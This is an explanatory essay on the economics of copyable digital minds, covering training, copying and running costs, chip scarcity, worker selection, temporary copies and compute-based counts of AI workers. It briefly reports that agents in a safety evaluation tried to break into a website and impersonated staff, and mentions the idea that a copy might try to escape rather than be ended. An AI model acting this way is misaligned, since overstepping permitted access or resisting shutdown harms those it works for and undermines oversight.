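# The Economics of Copyable Digital Minds and Firms' Demand for Resources

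## What is a copyable digital mind, and what does a copy cost?

A digital mind is a computer program that can do the mental work of a skilled person, such as drafting a contract, closing accounts or finding a software bug. It is stored as a file, so whoever holds the file can copy it. A firm with one good digital worker can therefore have thousands more without recruiting or training anybody, as long as it has enough computers to run them. The economics of copyable digital minds concerns how copying affects costs, output and wages, and how strongly it would push firms to acquire chips, electricity and land. Whether such a program feels anything matters to the economics only if the answer would change what a copy costs or who is allowed to make one.

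One of the two kinds of copyable digital mind is a brain emulation, which engineers would make by scanning a human brain and simulating it. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) described the steps in *If Uploads Come First*. Neuroscientists first learn to model small units of the brain (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as its neighbours act on it. Technicians then take one real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer runs the assembled model, and if the unit models are good enough, it responds to a given input much as the original person would. Nobody has to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows its language can do without understanding the program. He called the result an upload, and in later work an "em".

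An AI model comes from training instead. Developers start with a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. They change the weights step by step until the network predicts text and completes tasks well, then save the final weights as the file.

A copy of either kind is one running instance, not the stored file it starts from. Copies started from the same file are identical at first and become different as they do different work. An agent is a copy of an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to work through a task in many steps. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session as one agent.

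### Where the question came from

Hanson's essay appeared in *Extropy*, a small magazine for enthusiasts of future technology. He supposed that emulation would arrive before anyone could write human-level AI from scratch, and asked what an economy would look like if anyone could duplicate a trained adult worker. Among other things, he expected wages to fall steeply. A quarter of a century later, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) widened the subject to digital minds of every design. Shulman and Bostrom asked what moral claim such minds would have on the world's resources if they came to outnumber people, and one of their premises was that copying is cheap.

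In 2021, Holden Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* examined the economics of copying people without involving computers. It imagined a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that turns one person into two, and asked how fast an economy would grow if the machine could make any number of copies at a noticeable cost for each. A sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, replaced the machine with people made of software. As language models improved, writers applied the idea to them. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that the resources used to train a powerful model could later run millions of instances of it. By October 2025, the research group Epoch AI was counting running models as "digital workers" in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which pointed out that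 a company can double its chips in a year while nobody can double the human population.

### What exists in late 2026

No one has emulated a human brain. Google Research, in *A connectomics milestone*, reported a complete wiring map of the male fruit fly's brain and described a model of the human brain's 86 billion neurons as still out of reach. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, estimates that one is "likely a few decades" away. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. If that is right, cheaper chips alone would do little to speed up progress toward emulation.

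Firms already pay for work done by AI models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, researches a question and drafts a summary, analyses scientific data, and installs and tests software. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes per task.

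Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, which is a harder and more reliable check of whether they could hold down a job than a developer's own account. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they apply to people. Unlike most benchmarks, the tasks required the models to gather context for themselves. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the successors of both, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. One research organisation's workload is a narrow sample, but the results suggest that the models of late 2026 are digital minds for many tasks and not for whole jobs, so talk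 of "copying a worker" applies to them only with that limit.

### Three costs

The costs of a digital workforce are making the first mind, duplicating the file, and running each copy. These three costs differ by many orders of magnitude.

The first cost of an emulation is the scan. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion. The total is between $100 and $300 a neuron, nearly all of it for human labour. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 toward about $1 by 2030, and gives $100 billion as the benchmark budget for mapping a human brain. The cost per neuron would have to fall at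 least a hundredfold in seven years to get from Wellcome's estimate to $1, which presumably means that software takes over the checking.

Scanning a brain is also slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one mouse brain would take 80 microscope-years, or about four years with 20 machines. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning one at the same pace would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Even with a perfect wiring map, a simulation would still need settings for each neuron, such as the threshold at which it fires.

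The first costs of an AI model are the research that leads up to training and the training itself, which uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers rarely publish the cost of a single model. Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Developers use compute for research, training and serving customers, so any one model accounts for only part of these totals.

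Emulation and training also use different equipment. A developer that has trained a model already owns or rents the kind of chips that copies run on, whereas a laboratory that has scanned a brain owns a hall of microscopes, which cannot run copies. Amodei based his remark about millions of instances on the fact that developers already have these chips.

Copying the file costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive and crosses a 100-gigabit network link in about 80 seconds. An emulation would probably be larger. Hanson assumed 10<sup>15</sup> bits of memory, or 125 terabytes, for a brain running at ordinary speed. The same link would transfer that in just under three hours. A human replacement takes about twenty years to raise and often several more to train. Shulman and Bostrom note that an owner can also delete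 an outdated digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition.

Running the copy is the part that goes on costing money, and it needs a few terms.

- **Compute** is computing capacity. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in equivalents of a standard chip. Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, takes Nvidia's H100 as the standard, so ten chips that are each twice as capable count as 20 H100-equivalents.
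- **Inference** is running a finished model, as opposed to training it. A model that answers a customer's email is doing inference.
- A **token** is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of a word. A 750-word memo is roughly 1,000 tokens.

To generate each token, chips must fetch the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them, and the fetching often takes longer. A chip's FLOP rating is therefore a poor guide to how many copies it can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's figures based on this index show capacity for running agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The links matter because a large model's weights are often too big for one chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, for instance,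 assumes a leading open model running on racks of 72 connected chips. The scarce component is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, and Li and Bye treat its supply as the limit on how many chips manufacturers can make.

Emulations could need even more hardware. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. If all of Hanson's 125 terabytes had to be held in such memory, one emulation would need more than 400 chips. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI, so running the file that took three hours to send would require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Hanson assumed the 125 terabytes only as an example, and real emulations might need far less or far more.

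The running cost of a copy is what it takes to keep it working for an hour, including chips, power and upkeep. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and lasts five years, or about 43,800 hours. Its price works out to 91 cents an hour. If the chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds 12 cents, and there are further costs for the building, the network and interest. Ten copies sharing the chip would each cost a tenth of the total, while a copy that needs ten chips would cost ten times as much. Shulman and Bostrom, drawing on Hanson's later work, expect that running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well above human speed. A faster copy would therefore cost more per hour, so the fair comparison with people is the cost per worker-hour, where a worker-hour is the work that one skilled person does in an hour.

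Epoch AI finds in *Economic impact of AI* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The newest models are still expensive because buyers want better performance as soon as it is available. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

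The three parts fit into one line. Let *F* be the cost of the first mind, *d* the cost of duplicating the file, *r* the running cost per hour, *N* the number of copies and *H* the hours that each one works. Then

total cost = *F* + *N*·*d* + *N*·*H*·*r*

and the average cost of an hour's work is *F*/(*N*·*H*) + *d*/*H* + *r*. Take a first mind that costs $1 billion and copies that cost $5 an hour to run, and ignore *d*. Over a million hours of work the average is $1,005 an hour. Over a billion hours it is $6, and most of that is running cost. Hanson saw the likeness to ordinary software, where the first unit is expensive and the seller recovers the outlay by charging more than a further unit costs.

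### The file and the chip

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and non-rival if it doesn't. The file that stores a digital mind is non-rival, since starting ten thousand copies from it leaves it unchanged. A chip-hour is rival. Copies of the same AI model can share a chip and even one loaded set of weights, but each needs its own memory for the text it is working on. When the memory is full, the next copy has to wait or run elsewhere.

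Access to a non-rival good can still be restricted. A developer can keep its weights secret and sell only the use of them, and Hanson's uploads had reason to fear pirates who would steal one copy and run millions. But whoever lawfully holds the file has no shortage of the skill in it. A gifted human tax lawyer is scarce because there is only one of her and her hours are limited, while a digital tax lawyer of equal ability would be scarce only to the extent that hardware is. As Shulman and Bostrom write, software is easy to reproduce "provided computer hardware is available".

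The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay fixed. If nine clerks process 900 claims a day and a tenth raises the total to 980, the tenth clerk's marginal product is 80 claims a day. Suppose a firm has 100 chips, each fully occupied by one digital clerk. Another copy of the clerk's file has a marginal product of zero because no chip is free to run it. Adding a chip would let the firm run one more clerk, which increases output as long as there are claims left to process.

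That output sets the most a firm would pay for the chip, which may be well above what the chip costs to provide. The chip's owner can then earn scarcity rent, the income from an input in limited supply beyond the cost of providing it. If a chip-hour costs $2 to provide and customers short of chips bid $5 for it, the owner collects $3 of scarcity rent. Manufacturers can increase the supply of chips faster than any country can raise and train people, so the rent on a given chip may not last. But Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

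## What does a firm gain when it can copy its best worker?

A firm will bid more for a chip if it can run a better worker on it. Copying makes that worker better and cheaper in ways that employers of humans can't match. Most of the arguments for this come from work on brain emulations, written years before an AI model could do any part of an office job.

Hanson (2012) gave the basic account in the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, in which a firm trains one emulation and copies it as often as it likes. To keep the analysis simple, Hanson assumed that engineers can copy and run an emulation but can't extract the useful part or merge two copies that have diverged. Developers can modify AI models more freely by changing their weights, so some of the gains look different for these models.

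### One training bill

The mind in the earlier example costs $1 billion to make and $5 an hour to run. If the firm runs one copy for 2,000 hours, about a working year, the initial cost averages $500,000 an hour and the total is $500,005 an hour. If it runs a million copies for 2,000 hours each, the initial cost averages 50 cents an hour and the total is $5.50.

A firm with more copies can also justify spending more on training. Suppose another $200 million of training would make every hour of work worth $1 more. If each copy works 2,000 hours a year, a firm with one copy would gain $2,000 a year, and a firm with a million copies would gain $2 billion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies this idea in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay about companies whose workers and managers are all AI. He imagines staff with doctorates in every relevant field and a close knowledge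 of every system the company uses. An employer could not recover the cost of giving one person that much education.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) turned the same idea into a formula in *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for Epoch AI. Developers train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs a few dozen at most. Let *T* be the compute that goes into training and *I* the compute that runs the copies. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that twice as many copies of one model produce twice as much. They also assume that training and inference can stand in for each other: a developer who cuts *T* by a factor *x* can keep output the same by raising *I* by a factor *x*<sup>*c*</sup>. Together these give

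output ∝ *I* · *T*<sup>*c*</sup>

with *c* somewhere around 1, though the estimate is rough. A firm that doubles its chips can double both *T* and *I*, so its output rises by 2<sup>1+*c*</sup>, which is fourfold if *c* is 1. The exchange between training and inference works only over a few orders of magnitude, and beyond some point more training stops helping with a given task. The assumption about copies is also a strong one, because copies can repeat each other's mistakes and get in each other's way.

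AI developers already spread training costs over huge numbers of copies, but they pay again for each new model. The two models that led Epoch AI's office-work test in October 2026 both had successors by the middle of November. If the $1 billion mind is out of date after three months, its million copies have worked only about 500 hours each, and the initial cost is $2 an hour instead of 50 cents. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and some of that money goes into the next model. A firm that rents its digital workers pays part of these costs in the rental price.

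### The best candidate in every job

Suppose a firm has 1,000 posts and 1,000 applicants, whose daily output follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. If the applicants are human, the firm hires them all and gets about 100,000 units a day. If they are digital, the firm can test them all and fill every post with a copy of the best one. The best of 1,000 applicants is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or about 165 units a day, so the same 1,000 posts produce about 165,000.

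Each additional candidate a firm considers adds less to the expected quality of the best one. The best of 100 candidates is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. More variety among the candidates helps directly, because the best candidate's lead over the mean grows in proportion to the standard deviation. This explains Hanson's (2016) remark in *The Age of Em* that employers of emulations would want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary little. Varied trainees are useful because the firm can copy a brilliant one a million times and loses only one course of training on each failure.

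The calculation assumes that the test predicts job performance perfectly. If test scores correlate at only 0.5 with performance, the expected gain halves to 1.6 standard deviations. A firm that picks badly also fills every post with the same bad worker.

Hanson expected selection to go so far that the 1,000 most productive clans, each consisting of all the copies of one original human, would earn most of the wages in an economy of emulations. Firms might also copy whole groups. Patel suggests duplicating small teams that have already worked well together and assigning them to a thousand projects at once. Hanson had proposed copying teams for a different reason, so that copied workers wouldn't lose track of which copies of their friends were still their friends.

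Karnofsky argues that much of the economy consists of making the most of a few people whose time is short, such as chief executives, star performers and leading scientists. Others plan their work around these people's schedules. If the biologist Jennifer Doudna could copy herself, some copies could run every experiment she has no time for, and others could become physicists or chemists.

Karnofsky then extends the argument to economic growth. More people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output fed more people. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and copying would restore it. In his toy example, 100 people produce 100 units in the first year. Each copy takes 10 units to make, and new ideas raise productivity by 5%. The next year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units together, which can be used to make more copies.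 A single firm could run the first half of this loop by spending its profits on hardware for more copies, provided customers wanted the extra output.

His sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, adds a training method that is impossible with humans. A digital person could make hundreds of copies of herself, have each try a different way of learning a skill, and then make more copies of the one that did best. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) had already described how a firm might do this on a larger scale. The firm would teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, delete all but the best performers, and build the next generation from those, so the improvements would accumulate.

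Any paying customer can already use the strongest AI model on the market for every job, but that model can do only part of the work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, from architecture to video, to a standard that a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of them when the benchmark came out. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a figure of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released newer versions. A thousand copies of that agent would finish the suitable projects faster, but they would still be unable to complete most of the others.

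The best model to copy also depends on the job. Early testers at the newsletter Latent Space were convinced that GPT-6 Astra belonged to a new class of fully capable AI engineers, though their enthusiasm is weaker evidence than graded work. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall in November on GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers eleven fields, yet Kan and colleagues rated it bad at software engineering. Because the top models cost too much for many tasks, a sensible firm will often copy the cheapest model that is good enough.

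### Copies for an afternoon

Recruiting a person takes weeks, and the firm keeps paying wages through the slack months. An accountancy firm might need 1,000 workers for the two months of tax season and 100 for the rest of the year. If it keeps 1,000 people on the payroll, it pays for 12,000 worker-months and gets 3,000 months of work. With digital workers, it can start 900 extra copies when the season opens and stop them when it closes. The saving depends on renting the chips, because if the firm buys enough for the busy season, nine tenths of them sit idle for the other ten months unless somebody else wants to rent them.

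Hanson takes short employment much further. He expects most of the work to be done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of the working day and end or retire by its close. Spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, partly because they need less hardware time. Hanson supposes that emulations might work 12 hours a day, so a copy that exists only for those hours needs half the hardware time of one that runs day and night, but the firm loses whatever the spur learned.

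One of his examples is a plumber who makes 1,000 copies of himself each morning. Every copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. Customers get 2,000 hours of plumbing, and the surviving plumber remembers an easy life of two-hour workdays. Another example is a programmer who outlines a large system and then splits into copies, one for each part. The copies may split again. As the parts pass their tests, most of the copies end, until one programmer is left who has written the whole system.

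The copies might object. Shulman thought that an emulation with ordinary self-concern would rather escape than stop existing after an hour's work. Hanson and Karnofsky both describe a gentler arrangement, in which the copy retires and runs at a very slow speed. If cost is proportional to speed, a copy that costs $5 an hour at full speed costs half a cent an hour at a thousandth of that speed, or about $44 a year. That is more than four times the $10 it cost to run the copy for its two hours of plumbing. If a law gave every temporary copy a long retirement, spurs would no longer be cheap for small jobs.

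AI companies currently face no such bill, and they already use short-lived copies routinely. An agent with a large task can start subagents, give each a part of it, collect the results and shut them down. *One unbroken Claude, or a thousand glued together?* (datawitch, 2026), a LessWrong post, points to a benefit unrelated to cost, which is that a fresh copy reviews code better than the agent that wrote it because the copy has not seen the reasoning behind the code. But Hanson's saving on leisure does not apply to AI models, because they have no leisure time to cut.

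### Paying for speed

A firm with human workers can get a job done sooner by offering overtime or adding people. Hanson assumes that an emulation's running cost rises in proportion to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. If so, a firm could run an emulation a hundred times faster than a human and get a hundred hours of work done in one hour, about four days sooner, at the same cost.

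Speed also reduces the number of people who have to agree. Hanson imagines a company of 341 employees in which every boss has four subordinates. The top three layers contain 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 bosses, who spend much of their time in meetings with each other. One boss running at 21 times normal speed could do the work of all 21 for the same hardware cost, without those meetings. Subordinates would speed up while they talked to him.

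Patel applies the idea to single decisions, arguing that once a firm can copy talent cheaply, the expensive jobs are those where more thinking is worth paying for. He suggests that a company of Google's size might spend $100 billion a year on compute for its AI chief executive, which could simulate how regulators and rivals would respond to thousands of possible strategies. The suggestion depends on these simulations being accurate enough to act on, and he offers no evidence that they would be.

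AI models offer only a small part of Hanson's range of speeds. A language model writes tokens one at a time, so extra chips speed up a single copy only to a point. Research is limited in the same way. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or other new technology to finish any one of them sooner. GPT-6 Astra takes about half as long as its predecessor to do a computer task, but customers could not have gotten the same improvement by spending more on the old model.

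### Brief one copy, start a thousand

Suppose a worker needs two hours to read up on a case and one hour to answer a question about it, and the firm has 1,000 questions. If 1,000 people take one question each, they work 3,000 hours in total. If the firm instead briefs one digital mind, saves its state and starts 1,000 copies from that point, the total is 1,002 hours.

Shulman pointed out that a firm could also choose when to save a worker's state. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on sleep, distraction and boredom. The firm would save an emulation's state regularly, find the one in which it worked best, and start a copy from there whenever a short task came in. For a longer job, the firm could save a new state after the emulation had done the necessary reading, then divide the remaining work into short pieces. He guessed that this might multiply output severalfold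 on tasks that take less than an hour. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* gives the example of an emulated surgeon who sleeps well one night. The hospital saves her state that morning and restarts from it whenever the working copy gets tired, so no copy needs to sleep again. This would work only for jobs in which nothing has to carry over from one day to the next.

For an AI model, the saved state is the weights together with the context, which is the text the copy works from, such as instructions, documents and notes. Trammell points out that new copies can start with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and experiment logs without any onboarding. AI models therefore already offer this advantage. A firm also doesn't need to find the hour when a model works best, because the model doesn't carry fatigue from one task to the next.

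The practical limit is space in the context. datawitch describes agents that fill about half of it with memories of past events, which may leave a subagent too little room for a data-heavy task. Somebody also has to write the first briefing, and agents can't always do it themselves. The models that Hong and colleagues tested had to find their own background information, and even the best fell well short of a perfect score. If a saved briefing contains an error, every copy receives it.

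### What one copy learns

A spur's experience is lost when it ends in the evening, but Patel's automated firm keeps what its copies learn. A central AI sends out specialised copies, each smaller and cheaper to run than itself, and then absorbs what they found out, either from written summaries or through direct changes to its weights. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. If one copy discovered why customers were leaving, every later copy would know, whereas a salesman in a human company could tell only a few colleagues.

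Hanson had ruled this out for emulations, at least at first. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to combine again. The firm then has to either keep returning to one general version, which may do each job worse than a specialist would, or let the specialists diverge and give up a common pool of skill. Patel and Hanson disagree mostly because Patel is writing about AI models and Hanson about brain emulations. Developers routinely adjust the weights of AI models, but nobody knows how to add one brain's memories to another.

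Agents that run on the same weights can learn together, as a small experiment shows. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial from a company that hosts open AI models, trains four agents as a team. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the tutorial, each agent holds a whole number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if one of them submits all four in the right order. All four agents run on one very small model, so each training update changes all of them at once. After 75 updates, their success rate had risen from 6.6% to 82.3%, and they used over a third fewer tokens. An untrained team that made eight attempts and kept the best reached 37.5% and used about thirteen times as many tokens as the trained team. The experiment took about five hours on two chips and cost roughly $50. Sorting four numbers is very different from office work, and the agents learned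 in a training run that somebody had set up, not on the job.

Copies of today's commercial models mostly share what they learn as text. For example, one agent notes that a supplier's website rejects orders after five o'clock, and the others read the note. This gets expensive as the workforce grows. If 1,000 copies each write a 100-token note every day and all of them read every note, they read 100 million tokens a day in total. With 10,000 copies, the total is 10 billion, because there are ten times as many notes and ten times as many readers. Updating the model's weights with what the copies learn would avoid the daily reading, but this usually has to wait for the developer's next round of training. Shared learning is therefore only partly available, and the instant, complete version in Patel's essay remains a guess.

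### Workers who want the same thing

Workers have interests of their own, and employers can't see everything they do. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and firms spend a lot of money making sure that staff do what the firm wants. Copies might reduce the problem because they start out with the same motives as the original worker.

Shulman used the word superorganism for an extreme case, a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Every copy begins with the loyalties of the saved emulation it was made from. The firm could give copies psychological tests, stage temptations for them, and monitor their software as it ran, until it was confident of how the saved version would behave. Experience might later change a copy's values, so each one would work for a short time before a fresh copy replaced it. The firm can spread the cost of testing across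 all the copies, as it can with training, so $10 million of tests comes to $10 a copy for a million copies.

He also saw a commercial reason for a clan to limit its copying. If a clan spent heavily on improving its skills and its members then copied themselves without limit, competition among them would push their pay down to the cost of hardware, and they would never recover the money. Members who shared an aim could agree to stay scarce without needing patents or courts to enforce the agreement.

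Hanson objected that workers with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that keeping values identical while copies adapt to different jobs may cost a lot. He argued that contracts and property rights already achieve much of what Shulman wanted, and might work better with emulations, since an emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. He conceded that workers who are all copies of one well-trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to cooperate.

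In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also expects copies of the same person to trust their clan more than people trust their families, and to negotiate over pay as a clan. A company staffed by 1,000 copies of one accountant may therefore face a workforce that bargains like a very united trade union and whose aims may differ from the firm's. Hanson thinks that societies of emulations would need strong rules against favouritism within clans.

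Patel makes a stronger claim for AI than Shulman does. In his hypothetical firm, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers, and he says that this eliminates the principal-agent problem inside the company. The problem would be worse between the AI executives and the shareholders, because the executives would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing. Patel gives his essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

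The case for common aims is weaker with today's models than with Shulman's tested emulations. Copies of one model behave alike, so a firm that tests one learns something about all of them. But a fault in the model is present in every copy, and the copies may not behave as the firm wants. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI, agents taking part in another company's safety evaluation tried to break into Epoch's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. Firms that use agents still have to check what they do.

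Trammell expects that AI models, unlike human researchers, will not leave a laboratory to found a competitor. That is true so far, and it is a large benefit to a developer that keeps its best model to itself. It is a much smaller benefit to a firm that rents the model, because the developer can rent the same model to the firm's rivals on the same day. Patel thinks companies would then have to compete on the information their copies have about the business. General Motors could rent engineers as skilled as Tesla's, but it would still lack Tesla's records of millions of hours of driving.

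## How is the number of copies for a period of work calculated?

A firm can estimate how many copies its chips will run with one division:

copies running at once = compute available per second ÷ compute one copy needs per second

The computing power needed to run one copy of a language model can be approximated from the model's size. To produce a token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's parameters, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations per token. If *N* is 100 billion and a copy writes 50 tokens a second, the copy needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. A firm with 1,000 chips, each rated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could in theory run 100,000 copies.

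In practice it would get far fewer, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that chips running a model deliver between 5% and 30% of their rated speed, which cuts the 100,000 copies to between 5,000 and 30,000. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models *N* is the number of active parameters.

### Copies, hours and speed

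The division gives the number of copies at one moment. A budget for a whole project fixes the product of copies, hours and speed. A budget that runs 1,000 copies for a year (8,760 hours) buys 8.76 million copy-hours. The same budget could run 8.76 million copies for one hour or, if cost is proportional to speed, 500 copies for a year at double speed.

The one-hour version works only if the firm can rent enough hardware at once. Suppose ten copies share a chip. Running 1,000 copies for a year takes 100 chips, while running 8.76 million copies for an hour takes 876,000. A firm limited to its own 100 chips can't run more than 1,000 copies at once at normal speed, however long it waits, and it can't save idle chip-hours from Sunday night for Monday morning.

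The cap on copies limits how quickly a firm can finish a project. If a project needs a million copy-hours of work and the firm's chips can run 1,000 copies at once, the project takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the firm rents capacity for another 9,000 copies, it finishes in 100 hours, or just over four days. The project uses the same number of copy-hours either way, provided the work divides cleanly among the copies.

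Running fewer copies at a higher speed is harder, because a language model writes its tokens one after another. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, estimates that one large model took about 20 milliseconds per token, which limits a single copy to about 50 tokens a second. The chips could work on many other requests during those 20 milliseconds.

*Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*, an essay by a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides the total output of a stock of chips by the same speed, 50 tokens a second, to get the number of copies. Chips that can produce 23 million tokens a second would run about 500,000 copies. Reading is quicker than writing because the chips can process a whole text at once. The essay therefore suggests that an AI could split into ten copies, follow ten lines of thought,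 and then read all ten results together before splitting again. This would partly make up for the limited speed of a single copy.

### What one training run could pay for

A developer that has just finished training a model already has a large cluster of chips. The developer can calculate how much text the model would produce if the same amount of compute were used to run copies of it.

Training costs more per token than running. In both cases the chips pass each token forward through the model, which takes 2*N* operations. In training they also make a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts the cost of that at twice the forward pass. Each training token therefore takes 6*N* operations. For a training set of *D* tokens:

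training compute ≈ 6*N* · *D*

tokens from the same compute ≈ 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*

The size of the model cancels out of the calculation, because a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute both to train on the same text and to run.

Some open models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to their developers. The compute used to train such a model would produce 45 trillion tokens if used to run it instead. If a person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in a working day, a figure explained below, this is about 190 million worker-days, or 750,000 worker-years of 250 days each.

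The number of copies depends on the period over which the firm uses this compute. If it uses the compute over 100 days, the chips produce about 5.2 million tokens a second, enough for 104,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. These copies work around the clock at about six times the speed of human thought, so they match some 2.7 million people who work eight hours a day and take weekends and holidays off. An estimate of "copies" and an estimate of "workers" can therefore differ 26-fold while describing the same amount of work.

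OpenAI's figures from the period before reasoning models give a rough check on the rule. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Epoch AI points out that models of that time trained on the order of 10 trillion tokens, which took as much compute as running the model for 30 trillion. A year of serving customers therefore used about as much compute as one training run.

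The result 3*D* leaves several things out, and they don't all push in the same direction.

Long contexts reduce the number of copies. The figure of 2*N* operations per token holds when a copy is working from a short text. As the text grows, the chips do more work for each new token, and each copy takes up more memory. An agent that has been reading contracts all morning therefore needs more computation per token than one that has just started.

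Inefficient and idle chips also reduce the number of copies. The derivation assumes that a chip does as much useful arithmetic when running a model as when training it. If the chip reaches 40% of its rated speed in training but only 10% when running the model, the same chip-hours yield about 11 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion, and the estimate falls from 750,000 worker-years to fewer than 190,000. Customers also send fewer requests at night, which can leave chips idle.

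Reinforcement learning, by contrast, increases the number of tokens the developer can run. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well the attempts went. This takes compute on top of the 6*ND* for reading text. If the developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for text, the whole training run takes 12*ND*, and the same compute could run the model for 6*D* tokens. The number rises because the developer had to own or rent more compute for training.

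If the developer immediately begins training another model, it can't use all its chips to run copies. Epoch AI argues that a developer should divide its compute about equally between training and running models, because it can trade one for the other. Suppose it uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running. If ten times the training compute lets it serve customers equally well with a tenth of the running compute, it can use 10 units for each and save 81. More generally, if *b* orders of magnitude of extra training compute save *a* orders of magnitude of running compute, total compute is lowest when training gets a share of *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, training gets two thirds of the compute, so even this uneven trade-off leaves the two amounts within a factor of two of each other.

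That makes the size of a training run a reasonable guide to how much compute a developer has for running copies, and most of the early estimates used it this way. It would no longer be a reasonable guide if developers ran out of ways to trade off training compute against compute for running copies, which Epoch AI says is the most likely way for its argument to be wrong.

### What counts as one worker

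Estimates vary mostly because people define a worker differently. One definition is based on the number of operations a human brain performs. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. Anyone who accepts this can estimate the number of workers by dividing the available compute, in operations a second, by 10<sup>15</sup>, without knowing anything about the model.

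Another way is to compare how fast people and models process words. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words, or roughly 500 tokens, a minute, which gives the 240,000 tokens used above over eight hours. *Counting AGIs*, the LessWrong essay mentioned earlier, lists slower rates of 52 words a minute for typing and 238 for reading. It also cites a deliberately generous figure from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, of 10 words a second for everything a person writes, says and thinks. A firm that uses typing speed will count more than eleven times as many workers on the same chips as one that uses Davidson's figure.

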